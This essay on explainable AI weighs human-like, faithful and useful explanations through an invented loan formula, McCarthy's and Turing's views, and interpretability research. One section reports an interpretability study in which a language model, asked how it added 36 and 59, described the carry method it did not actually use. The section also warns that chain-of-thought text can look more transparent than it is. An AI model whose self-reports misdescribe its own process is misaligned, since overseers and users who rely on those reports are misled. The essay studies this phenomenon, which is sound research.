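# Whether AI explanations should be judged by resemblance to human reasoning

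## The question and a worked example

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that studies how to tell people why an AI system produced a given output. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, trace it to the earliest days of AI, and especially to expert systems, which were programs that worked from explicit rules. Most current systems work from patterns in data instead of written rules, and explaining what they do takes some effort. Researchers disagree about whether a good explanation should resemble what a person would say in the same situation, give a true account of how the system reached its output, or help the reader. An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another, even when the model is simple enough to write on one line.

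### A loan model and three explanations

Suppose that a lender records three features of every application, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: high debt (D), a short credit history (H), and an application sent from an old phone (P). A model combines them as

score = D + H + 3P

and the lender refuses every application that scores 3 or more. One applicant has all three features. Her score is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, the lender turns her down, and she asks why. She might get any of these answers:

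- Explanation A: "You have high debt and a short credit history."
- Explanation B: "The score is D + H + 3P. Yours is 5, and we refuse at 3 or more."
- Explanation C: "The application came from an old phone."

A is what a loan officer would say, so it seems to meet the standard of human-likeness, which is how closely an explanation matches the one a person would give for the same output. B leaves nothing out, so it seems to meet the standard of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes how the model reached its output. C is harder to classify. Few loan officers would think of it, but it is short and the applicant can act on it before she applies again, so it seems to meet the standard of usefulness, which is how much an explanation helps a given reader with a given task. It also seems partly faithful, since 3 of her 5 points came from the phone.

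All three answers are true of the applicant, so checking the facts about her will not show which one best explains the refusal. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) makes the more general point that an explanation may make sense to its reader and still misreport the model, get the facts wrong, or fail by the standards of its field. Answer A is right that the applicant has high debt, and any banker would accept that as a ground for refusing credit, but this does not establish that A faithfully reports how the model reached its decision.

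Plausibility, a concept close to human-likeness, is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the word this way in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and contrast it with faithfulness. Others use it more loosely. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) uses it to mean agreement with human knowledge and expectations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers commonly measure it by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators marked as relevant. Strictly, that comparison measures human-likeness, and it can stand in for plausibility only to the extent that people believe what they would have said themselves. An applicant who has read that lenders look at phone data might find C quite convincing, though no loan officer would have offered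 it. Comprehensibility, or whether the intended reader can follow the explanation, differs from both, since she may follow C easily and not believe it.

C has a counterpart in medical imaging. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights the background looks wrong to anyone who knows where the tumour is, but it may still correctly describe what the classifier does. In such a case, the explanation looks odd because the model is flawed, and a more natural-sounding explanation would hide the flaw.

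### What an explanation consists of

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) draw on the philosophy of science to divide an explanation into the thing to explain, the material that explains it, and a process that links the two. For B, the thing to explain is the refusal, the material is the formula and the applicant's three values, and the process is arithmetic.

An explanation can cover one output or the whole model. A and C explain a single refusal, while the formula in B covers every possible applicant, since three yes-or-no features allow only eight combinations. Sheh and Monteath call explanations of particular decisions "justification" and explanations of the model's more general behaviour "teaching". They also distinguish explanations of how a model uses its inputs from explanations of how it came to be as it is, and find that researchers have largely neglected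 the second kind. None of the three answers to the applicant explains why an old phone counts three times as much as high debt. That would require the model's history, which matters to an engineer who has to repair the model, though perhaps not to the applicant. For example, people with old phones may have defaulted more often in the lender's records.

The explainer can be a person (such as the loan officer), a separate piece of software, or the AI system itself. Authors disagree over whether the definition of an explanation should include the reader. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) holds that nobody can define the explanation of a system's decision without reference to the person who receives it. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) also starts from an audience and what that audience wants to do with the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues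 argue instead that adding complexity to an explanation does not stop it from being one, just as a deduction from twenty premises is as much a deduction as one from two. Complexity can destroy understanding, they argue, but understanding varies with the reader. On their account, B is an explanation for everybody, including an applicant who cannot read formulas. The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation", because both sides accept that the same text may help an engineer understand a decision without helping a customer.

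The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a judgment of that February, describes a case much like the invented one. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data were used in the decision and how, and that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". In the Court's view, handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not sufficiently concise or intelligible. The Court said it might be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation must therefore be both faithful and comprehensible. B is faithful and much shorter than any real credit formula, but sending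 it on its own would still be risky.

Explanations also differ in form. An explanation can score each input, state a rule, use ordinary sentences, or describe the computation inside the model. In the loan model, the rule and the computation are the same because the model consists only of a sum, but in larger models they differ.

### Trained models, neural networks and language models

A trained model is a program that gets some of its numbers from data rather than from a programmer. The lender's engineers could have chosen only the general form of the score, a weighted sum of D, H and P, and let a procedure search for the weights that best fit the records of past loans. That search would then have produced the 3 in front of P, which might have surprised everyone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such models learn, but not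 what they learn.

A neural network is a trained model with very many weights, made up of layers of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of numbers from other nodes, applies a simple function to it, and passes the result on, until the last layer gives the output. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to sort mammograms into four classes of breast density. It has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 images. In testing, it agreed with expert assessments in 77% of cases across the four classes, and in 87% when classifying tissue only as dense or not dense.

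Every output of that network can be explained in the manner of B, by listing all the weights and connections, along with the numbers in the input image, and doing the arithmetic. Erasmus and colleagues count this as a perfectly good explanation that hardly anyone could understand. Sheh and Monteath consider a similar printout of all the weights and the values at every node, and dismiss it for all but the most trivial problems as neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful.

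There may be a limit in principle as well as in practice. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that four conditions cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance by the AI system, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation. The loan model avoids this limit only because its environment has just eight possible cases. But to be completely faithful in the proof's sense, an explanation must describe the system's whole behaviour and distinguish it from every other system. A readable and accurate account of one refusal, or of one mammogram, may still be possible.

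A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece, and chatbots run on such models. Many now write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called the model's chain of thought, and people often read it as the model's reasoning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to letting models spend more computing power on such steps. A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output. If the lender replaced its formula with a language model, the words of A might appear in the chain of thought before the refusal or in the reply to the applicant's question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) observes that such text creates a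 strong impression of transparency. It uses the form in which people explain themselves to one another, and a reader can easily forget that the model still computes its output through the 18 layers of arithmetic, or many more.

### Explaining afterwards and building to be readable

A post hoc explanation comes after the output, from a separate step or method. Much of the work on such explanations concerns feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. For the loan model, one can read the scores off the formula: 1 for debt, 1 for the short history, 3 for the phone. One can't do this for a network, so two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, use a simpler model as a substitute. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes them as fitting a readable model, such as a short weighted sum, to predict the network's outputs for inputs close to the one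 in question. The weights of this model then serve as the scores. For text or images, the result usually appears as a heat map, with the important words or pixels in stronger colours.

Scores of this kind show which inputs mattered but may not show how they mattered. Sheh and Monteath treat this as a separate distinction. C identifies an input, while B also gives the rule for using it, including the threshold at which a score leads to a refusal.

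Instead of explaining a model afterwards, developers can build one that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules, a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision), or the loan formula itself. Sheh and Monteath think the difference matters a lot. They point out that countless explanations fit any decision, just as countless curves pass through a single point, and only one matches the actual process. A post hoc explanation may fit the decisions people have checked and be wrong about others, and in general the only way to find out where it fails is to try more cases. A user may also be unable to tell a post hoc explanation from one that describes the actual process.

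Jacovi and Goldberg are less sure that a readable design guarantees a faithful explanation, and they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that has to be verified. Their example is attention, a part of many language-processing networks that assigns weights to the words of the input. Some researchers took those weights as a ready-made explanation of the output, but several studies from 2019 cast doubt on their faithfulness. How an explanation was produced is therefore evidence about its faithfulness, and fairly good evidence for something as small as the loan formula, but the explanation still has to be tested.

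Mechanistic interpretability directly studies a trained network's internal computations to find out what they do. In principle, this could yield an account as true as the list of weights and much shorter. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that its methods are currently so complex that their use is largely limited to people with advanced expertise.

### Human-like systems and human-like explanations

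Whether an AI system should reason as a person does is a different question from whether its explanations should read like a person's, but people easily take an answer to one for an answer to the other. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field, answered no to the first question in his definition of AI. Suppose that the lender drops the phone from its model and refuses whenever D + H reaches 2. The new model works much as a cautious loan officer would. It gives the same result for the same applicant, and A, word for word, is now a faithful explanation. A was just as human-like under the old model, although that model did not work as a person would. A human-like system can also come with an explanation that is not human-like, since the lender could send out only the new formula.

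A system's outputs are not enough to establish how it works inside. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) distinguishes human-level from human-like systems. A system may solve mathematical problems as well as people do using entirely different methods, and it may even reach human-like judgments through internal representations that are not human at all.

*Black Box Deployed* (2025) contains the objection that demanding human-like, rule-based explanations from language models assumes that they reason in a similar way. This objection is fair against someone who wants an explanation to be both human-like and faithful, but weaker against someone who only wants it in plain words. C, for example, describes in plain words a method that no loan officer uses.

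Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, keep the two questions apart better than most. They argue that developers should be able to offer AI that reasons as its users would and reports that reasoning truthfully, especially where the stakes are high. They grant that AI can, at least in theory, explain its decisions without relying on human reasoning. In a pilot survey, they described three imaginary systems to 150 people in the United States. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its output. The second explained itself accurately, but its reasoning could feel foreign. The third explained itself accurately and reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would.

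When asked to assume equal accuracy, 86.6% of participants could imagine situations in which they would prefer the human-reasoning system. A statistically significant majority preferred it in 5 of 16 domains, including bail decisions, medical allocation and military targeting. People were least likely to have any preference about weather forecasts and scheduling meetings. The choices were hypothetical, and only one option had the flattering description "thoughtful, informed". The options also didn't include a system that reasons unlike a human but explains itself in human-sounding terms, which is what the applicant gets when the lender runs D + H + 3P and answers with A.

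## McCarthy's definition and the dispute over copying human intelligence

McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, defines AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, especially intelligent computer programs". He adds that AI is related to using computers to understand human intelligence but "does not have to confine itself to methods that are biologically observable". The article is written for lay readers, and he warns them that other researchers do not share all of his opinions.

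McCarthy defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and holds that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. Under this definition, a machine can be intelligent even if it achieves its goals by a method no person or animal uses. He answers "Sometimes but not always or even usually" to the question of whether AI is about simulating human intelligence. He says researchers can learn something by watching how they and other people solve problems, but most work in AI studies the problems rather than the people. Researchers may use methods that nobody has observed in people, or that need far more computing than a person could do.

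McCarthy doubts that tests designed for people reveal much about machines. A child who can repeat back a long sequence of digits tends to be good at other intellectual tasks too, but even a very limited computer can do the same. He therefore expects a computer's IQ score to have little to do with how useful the computer is.

The clause about biology allows AI to use human methods as well as others. McCarthy describes two main lines of research. In the biological line, researchers study people and imitate their psychology or physiology, because people are intelligent. In the phenomenal line, they study common-sense facts about the world and the problems it presents to anyone with goals, and try to state them formally. He thinks both lines should eventually succeed, but describes them as a race in which both seem to be moving slowly.

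All of this concerns the methods by which machines achieve goals. The definition does not mention explanations.

### The Dartmouth proposal

McCarthy had helped to write an earlier and more ambitious statement, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It was a request to the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a study in the summer of 1956, and it starts from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. "Simulate" need not mean copying here, because the proposal also uses the word for a computer that takes over another machine's job, which a computer can do without reproducing that machine's parts.

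A mailing list attached to the proposal of August 1955 defines the problem as making a machine behave in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The list must be later than the proposal, since it includes people who took part in the summer project. Its definition uses human behaviour as the standard but leaves the method open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* objects that definitions of this kind "duck the question" of whether behaviour that indicates intelligence in a person also indicates it in a machine.

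Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the proposal's four authors, saw two ways to make a machine show originality. Researchers could find out how the brain does it and copy the process, or they could take a class of problems that require originality and look for a program that solves them. He thought either approach would probably succeed in the end. He had put most of his own effort into copying the brain, because he felt that such a hard problem required mastering all the relevant science. He had learned something about nets of neurons from experiments with simulated nerve cells, but he had not found a way to solve problems that need originality. Rochester's two approaches are nearly the same as the two lines of research that McCarthy described in 2007.

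### The human case in McCarthy's own account

McCarthy's 2007 definition of intelligence is based on achieving goals instead of on comparison with people, but he admits that this replacement is incomplete. When his imaginary questioner asks for a solid definition that does not depend on human intelligence, he answers "Not yet", because researchers cannot yet say in general which computational procedures they want to call intelligent.

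McCarthy had made a similar admission in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence* (1971), where he wrote that researchers have had to define AI as making computers solve the problems that people are called intelligent for solving. He thought this definition was good enough in the short run, since many problems clearly required intelligence when people solved them and no one could yet get a machine to solve them. In the long run, he hoped "intelligent" might become a technical term in a theory of intelligence, but by 2007 he still had no such theory. On his account, then, AI need not use human methods, but people still help to determine which tasks count as requiring intelligence.

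McCarthy's remarks on games are harder to reconcile with his definition. He says researchers may use more computing than people can do, yet he complains that chess programs reach grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". The Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. McCarthy thinks competition and commerce spoiled the comparison, and he likens the result to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races.

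The same fault was plainer in Go, which the programs of the time played very badly. A human player divides a position into parts, analyses each one, and then considers how they interact. Human chess players do this too, but chess programs treated the position as a whole. They compensated with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions in the case of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion. McCarthy concludes from such cases that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as people, its designers do not understand the mechanisms needed to do the task efficiently.

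The two positions are compatible if the complaint is about what researchers learn. A program that wins by examining 200 million positions a second may be good engineering even if its designers learn little about intelligence from it. But McCarthy still judges efficiency by comparison with human players. He has no independent way to tell how much computation chess needs, and his evidence that the programs do too much is that people succeed with so little.

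### Turing and the one-sided test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. In the version McCarthy describes, now known as the Turing test, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person.

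Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Machines might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game satisfactorily anyway. His reply leaves open how to judge a machine that fails.

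McCarthy calls the Turing test one-sided because a machine that passes should certainly count as intelligent, but a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about people to imitate one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point and adds that even machines smarter than people might be unable to mimic them well enough to pass. Dismissing a machine's competence merely because its method differs from the human one would be mechanistic chauvinism.

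One of Turing's sample exchanges suggests that a machine might have to give a wrong answer to pass as human. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that gave the right answer immediately would be better at arithmetic but easier to recognise as a machine.

Turing also wanted to allow machines that work even though their builders, having used a largely experimental method, cannot satisfactorily describe how they operate. He then restricted the game to digital computers, but a trained neural network runs on one and fits his description fairly well.

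### Newell and Simon's programs and the comparison with flight

Other researchers wanted AI to resemble human intelligence, which McCarthy thought optional. In *Computational Intelligence*, Jordan and Russell distinguish AI as an engineering discipline that creates intelligent machines from AI as an empirical science that models human intelligence on computers, and they regard the two views as complementary. Both aims date from the start of the field. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* reports the philosopher James Moor's view that the researchers at the 1956 meeting also wanted a framework for understanding human intelligence.

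Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to that meeting with a program called the Logic Theorist, which could prove elementary theorems of logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, those present agreed it was a remarkable achievement. The program proved 38 of the first 51 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Newell and Simon extended its techniques to other kinds of problem in the General Problem Solver.

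They also treated programs as theories of how people think. They had people think aloud while solving problems, then compared a program's steps with the records. This is a much stricter test than Turing's, because a program could find a correct proof and still fail as a theory of human thought if it took a route that no person would take.

In 1971 McCarthy described the work of Newell, Simon and their collaborators as the most extensive attempt to correlate human performance with that of programs. He thought a researcher who could not get a program to do a task might benefit from finding out how people do it, and that a psychologist with a theory of how people do it would benefit from trying to program it. Without that attempt, he thought, the theory was likely to stay too vague for anyone to be sure it specified a mechanism.

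Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in the 1990s that imitating people was the wrong goal for AI, and compared it with attempts to fly by imitating birds. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Engineers succeeded by working out the principles of lift and control, which apply to both birds and aeroplanes.

Hayes and Ford's comparison with flight is good evidence that a machine can share an animal's ability without sharing its method. But observers can see whether something is flying without comparing it to a bird, and McCarthy concedes with his "Not yet" that nobody has an equally independent test for intelligence. The comparison therefore gives stronger support to letting machines use nonhuman methods than to judging their intelligence without reference to humans.

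### The case for human-like systems

Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in 2017 that engineers should build machines that learn and think as people do. People can learn a new concept from very few examples, while the neural networks of the time needed a great many. Lake and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the causal models that people build of the world, including an early understanding of how objects move and what other people want. Their complaint that machines need too many examples resembles McCarthy's complaint that chess programs use too much computation.

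*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* bases its case more on the needs of people who work with the machines. People are practised at imagining what others think and predicting what they will do. If an AI system reasons and behaves like a person, its users can apply the same skill to it, which makes cooperation easier and takes less mental effort. Human-like systems could also stand in for people in simulations, for instance when a researcher wants feedback on a pilot study.

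The paper explains what "human-like" means using three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry them out. Turing's game tests only outward behaviour, while Newell and Simon were also interested in the steps. A researcher who copies the brain's physiology wants resemblance in the physical parts as well.

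The paper judges human likeness by behaviour, but it requires more than giving the answers people give. A human-like system should also make similar errors, be unsure where people are unsure, and vary in its answers as a population of people does. To see whether existing tests measure this, its authors gave 117 participants 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, on subjects such as moral judgment, irony and other people's beliefs. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. In one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so a system could score well on it by disagreeing with most people. For example, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is officially labelled "unsupportive", but participants gave it a mean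 rating of 69.4 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

These results concern the quality of the tests and do not show that human-like systems are easier to work with. That claim rests on other research and on a plausible argument, but users can predict a system's behavior this way only as far as it resembles a person's. A system that behaved like a person in familiar cases but not in others could lead users to trust it when they should not.

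The disagreement with McCarthy is also narrower than it appears. The paper grants that protein structure prediction and weather forecasting do not need human-like systems, and that copying human errors may be counterproductive in proving theorems. It argues most strongly for human-like systems on subjective matters, such as whether a joke is funny or an action is permissible, where no answer is correct independently of what people think. McCarthy said only that AI in general does not have to copy people, which is consistent with wanting some systems to do so.

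### The argument for freedom of method

McCarthy does not set out his reasons as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it from his answers:

1. AI aims to build machines that achieve goals, and intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve them.
2. Different computational methods can achieve the same goal.
3. Human methods suit human brains, and may not be the best ones for a computer.
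4. People can judge whether a machine achieves its goals without knowing whether it works as a person does.

It follows that researchers may use any method that achieves the goals, whether or not people use it.

A critic of the claim that AI is about achieving goals can reply that some goals refer to people. A program that has to recognise dark humour, for example, succeeds only if its judgments match human ones. This is a fair point about the program's output, but it leaves the method open, since the program might match human judgments using methods entirely unlike a person's. A more radical critic denies that achieving goals is enough for intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a system could produce human-like outputs without any genuine cognitive processing. If he is right, a machine whose method involves no thinking is not intelligent, however well it performs. But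 his argument does not show that all thinking must be human in kind.

McCarthy himself supplied an objection to the claim that different methods can reach the same goal. In 1971 he concluded that many intellectual mechanisms "are required by the problems they are used to solve", and will be the same whether they come from evolution, learning or conscious reasoning. His example is alpha-beta, a shortcut in games such as chess. Suppose a program has found a move that gains 5 points. It then examines a second move and finds an opponent's reply that would limit the gain to 3. The program can drop the second move without looking at the opponent's other replies, because this reply already makes it worse than the first move. McCarthy maintains that everyone who plays uses this shortcut, including the programmers who left it out of their programs, and that good play requires it or something equivalent,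 "whether the player be man, machine, or Martian".

McCarthy (1979) later extended the point to thinking about other minds. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he imagines robots that live in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule. The robots know the rule and the starting position, but they cannot calculate the future in time because simulating their world takes longer than the world takes to run. No cleverer general method would help, because a robot that could predict its own actions could be built to do the opposite. McCarthy claims that a robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others to compete with them, though he admits he has no idea how to prove this. He suggests that much of human mental structure is a requirement of successful problem solving rather than an accident of evolution.

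If McCarthy is right about this, machines and people will often arrive at the same mechanism because they face the same problem. Researchers can still choose among methods, but fewer will work than the argument implies. McCarthy does not claim that every mechanism will be shared, and the words "or something equivalent" allow for considerable differences in detail.

Computer hardware gives some support to the claim that human methods may not suit computers. McCarthy points out that computers have plenty of speed and memory but lack mechanisms that their designers do not understand, and he thinks it very likely that AI can usefully organise its mechanisms differently from people. The objection is that people remain the best available example of flexible intelligence, so a designer who ignores them may miss something important. The chess programs of 1971 might consider the same pointless pawn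 move fifty times while choosing their opening move, because they did not carry a conclusion from one line of play to another, whereas a human player would dismiss the move. This is a good reason to study people, but a designer can borrow one human technique without copying the rest.

The last premise, that people can judge success without knowing the method, is the most doubtful in practice. MYCIN, an expert system from 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. McCarthy reports that it did better than medical students or practising doctors, provided that its users observed its limitations. MYCIN represented bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, doctors, hospitals, death or recovery. Someone who saw only its successes might reasonably have assumed it knew what any doctor knows, and relied on it in a case that required such knowledge. McCarthy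 concluded that the usefulness of such systems depends on their users having common sense.

A draughts program by Arthur Samuel had a similar gap. It learned by adjusting the numbers it used to value positions, and it drew some games with the United States champion until he learned how it played. But it could get into a position where one enemy king held down two of its pieces for the rest of the game. This danger lay too far ahead for the program to find by searching, and programmers could not add the knowledge because no setting of the numbers corresponded to it. The draws with the champion were evidence of the program's strength, but they gave little indication of where it would fail.

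These cases show that a machine's past success is weak evidence of how it will perform in new situations unless something is known about how it works. They do not oblige engineers to copy people. Resemblance to people is one possible basis for prediction, and direct study of the mechanism is another.

### When to say that a machine believes something

If machines need not work the way people do, it is less clear when ordinary mental words apply to them. In 1979 McCarthy asked separately when a statement such as "the machine believes that the room is too cold" is legitimate and when it is useful. He considered it legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or repair or improve it.

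McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat, which turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no opinions about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo. He maintains that this description is legitimate, partly to provoke people who consider such talk sloppy, but concedes that nobody needs it to understand a thermostat. The description is slightly more useful for thermostats in general, because the same beliefs can be ascribed to them even though they measure temperature in different ways.

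Such descriptions become more useful as machines become more complicated. A time-sharing system divides one computer among many users, and the people who repair it are often not the people who wrote it. If it does not run a user's program, a repairer can ask whether it believes that the user has just had a turn, has used up his quota, or does not want to run anything. The repairer may need surprisingly little knowledge of how the system works internally to test these guesses. Such guesses can also miss the fault entirely, as they did when the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot. He wondered which of two thermostats held a false belief, but neither did, and the cause was a stuck valve.

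McCarthy argues that describing a program in mental terms is useful even to someone who has its complete listing. That person could in principle work out everything the program will do by simulating it, but the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations would establish a general statement about its behaviour. The program's state at a given moment is also usually hard to observe directly. Its beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the code, and are likely to be close to what the designer had in mind. Someone repairing the program can therefore first identify a fault as a false belief, then look for the part of the program that represents it.

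McCarthy limits which beliefs people can ascribe to a machine. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, change in a reasonable way, and make the machine's behaviour look fairly rational given its goals. If the machine makes assertions, its beliefs should include them, unless there is reason to think it has a goal that involves lying. He also prefers to ascribe only as many beliefs as are needed to account for the behaviour, which ensures that stones have none. None of this assumes that the machine stores sentences or has anything like a human brain. On this account, saying that a thermostat believes something describes it in human terms without claiming that it works as a person does.

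Someone might say that the lender's formula, D + H + 3P, "thinks an old phone is a bad sign". This seems legitimate, since the same words about a loan officer would also mean that an old phone counts against the applicant. The description adds little because the formula is short enough to read. A similar description of a large neural network could be much more useful, and McCarthy expected mental descriptions to help most with things whose structure people know very incompletely. However, one of his reasons does not apply to a trained network, because its designers had no particular set of beliefs in mind for it. Anyone who ascribes beliefs to the network therefore has to test them against what it does.

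## How far AI systems' methods resemble human ones

McCarthy's definition allows a machine to achieve its goals by any method, so researchers have to find out by experiment how closely a system's methods resemble human ones. The answer depends on whether they compare outputs, the steps used to reach them, or internal representations of the problem, because a system can match a person in one of these respects without matching in the others.

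### Outputs, steps and representations

Two pupils can add 36 and 59 in different ways. One uses the method most schools teach, adding the ones (6 + 9 = 15), writing 5, carrying 1, and adding the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9) to get 95. The other rounds 59 up to 60, adds 36 to get 96, and subtracts 1. Both methods give the right sum for every pair of numbers, so right answers alone can't show which one a pupil used. Mistakes can help show this, because a pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, while one who forgets to subtract the 1 gets 96.

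The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also produce it by the same steps, built from the same basic operations. The two ways of adding are only weakly equivalent. Weak equivalence is still a fairly strict standard, because it covers every input. The lender's original model (refuse when D + H + 3P is at least 3) and its replacement (refuse when D + H is at least 2) both refuse the applicant who has all three features, but they give different results for four of the eight possible applicants, so they are not weakly equivalent.

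Two systems can also follow the same steps with different representations. A computer can add in columns and carry, as the first pupil does, but in binary, where 36 is 100100, 59 is 111011 and the sum is 1011111. The two pupils, by contrast, both use decimal digits but follow different steps. Marr's scheme puts steps and representations on one level, but it helps to separate them here, because researchers may learn which things a model represents as similar without learning what it does with those representations.

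### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model the company released in October 2024. One node of the network usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers could not directly identify what each node does. They therefore trained a substitute for part of the network that approximately reproduces its activity with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9.

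For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features activated which others on the way to the output, and kept only the most important connections. They treated the resulting diagram as a hypothesis about the original model. They tested it by suppressing or replacing features in that model and checking whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

To find out what the features do in addition, they recorded the activity of each on 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the model works on 36 + 59 by two routes at once:

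- The approximate route combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at "the sum is near 92".
- The exact route deals only with the last digits. It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at "the sum ends in 5".

The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. It gets the final 5 from 6 and 9 as if from a memorised table, which many people have also memorised. But it gets the tens digit from a rough estimate of the whole sum, rather than by carrying from the ones as in the schoolbook method.

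The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced how it produced 95 in this longer conversation too, and found the same features as before. The model had therefore described a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the way it had used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums and to do them separately. In their account, it learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, while it developed its own method of adding because that method produced right answers during training.

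This is good evidence that the model did not do what it described. It is much weaker evidence that no person adds as the model does, because the researchers compared the model with the textbook method and did not study people. Someone who thinks "a bit over 90, and it must end in 5" is doing something fairly similar. The technique gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases where it worked. The substitute network also leaves some of the original model's activity unexplained.

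However, the researchers found that the model also uses its addition features in text that isn't an explicit addition problem. The feature for 6 + 9 was active on a table of astronomical measurements, where a period had started at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

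### Addition as rotation

An earlier experiment found a method further from anything taught in schools. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. With 12 numbers, 9 + 5 = 2, just as five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, describes the network as having one layer and the task as having 113 numbers, from 0 to 112.

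The network converts addition into rotation around a circle. With 113 numbers, one step round the circle is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. Adding 100 and 50 means turning 100 steps (318.6 degrees) and then 50 more (159.3 degrees). The total is 477.9 degrees, or 117.9 after removing a full turn, which is 37 steps. This is correct, since 150 − 113 = 37.

The network has no dial to turn, so it does the same thing with trigonometry. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. First, the network represents each input as a cosine and a sine, cos(ωa) and sin(ωa) for the number a, where ω sets the size of a step. It does the same for b. Then it combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

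cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

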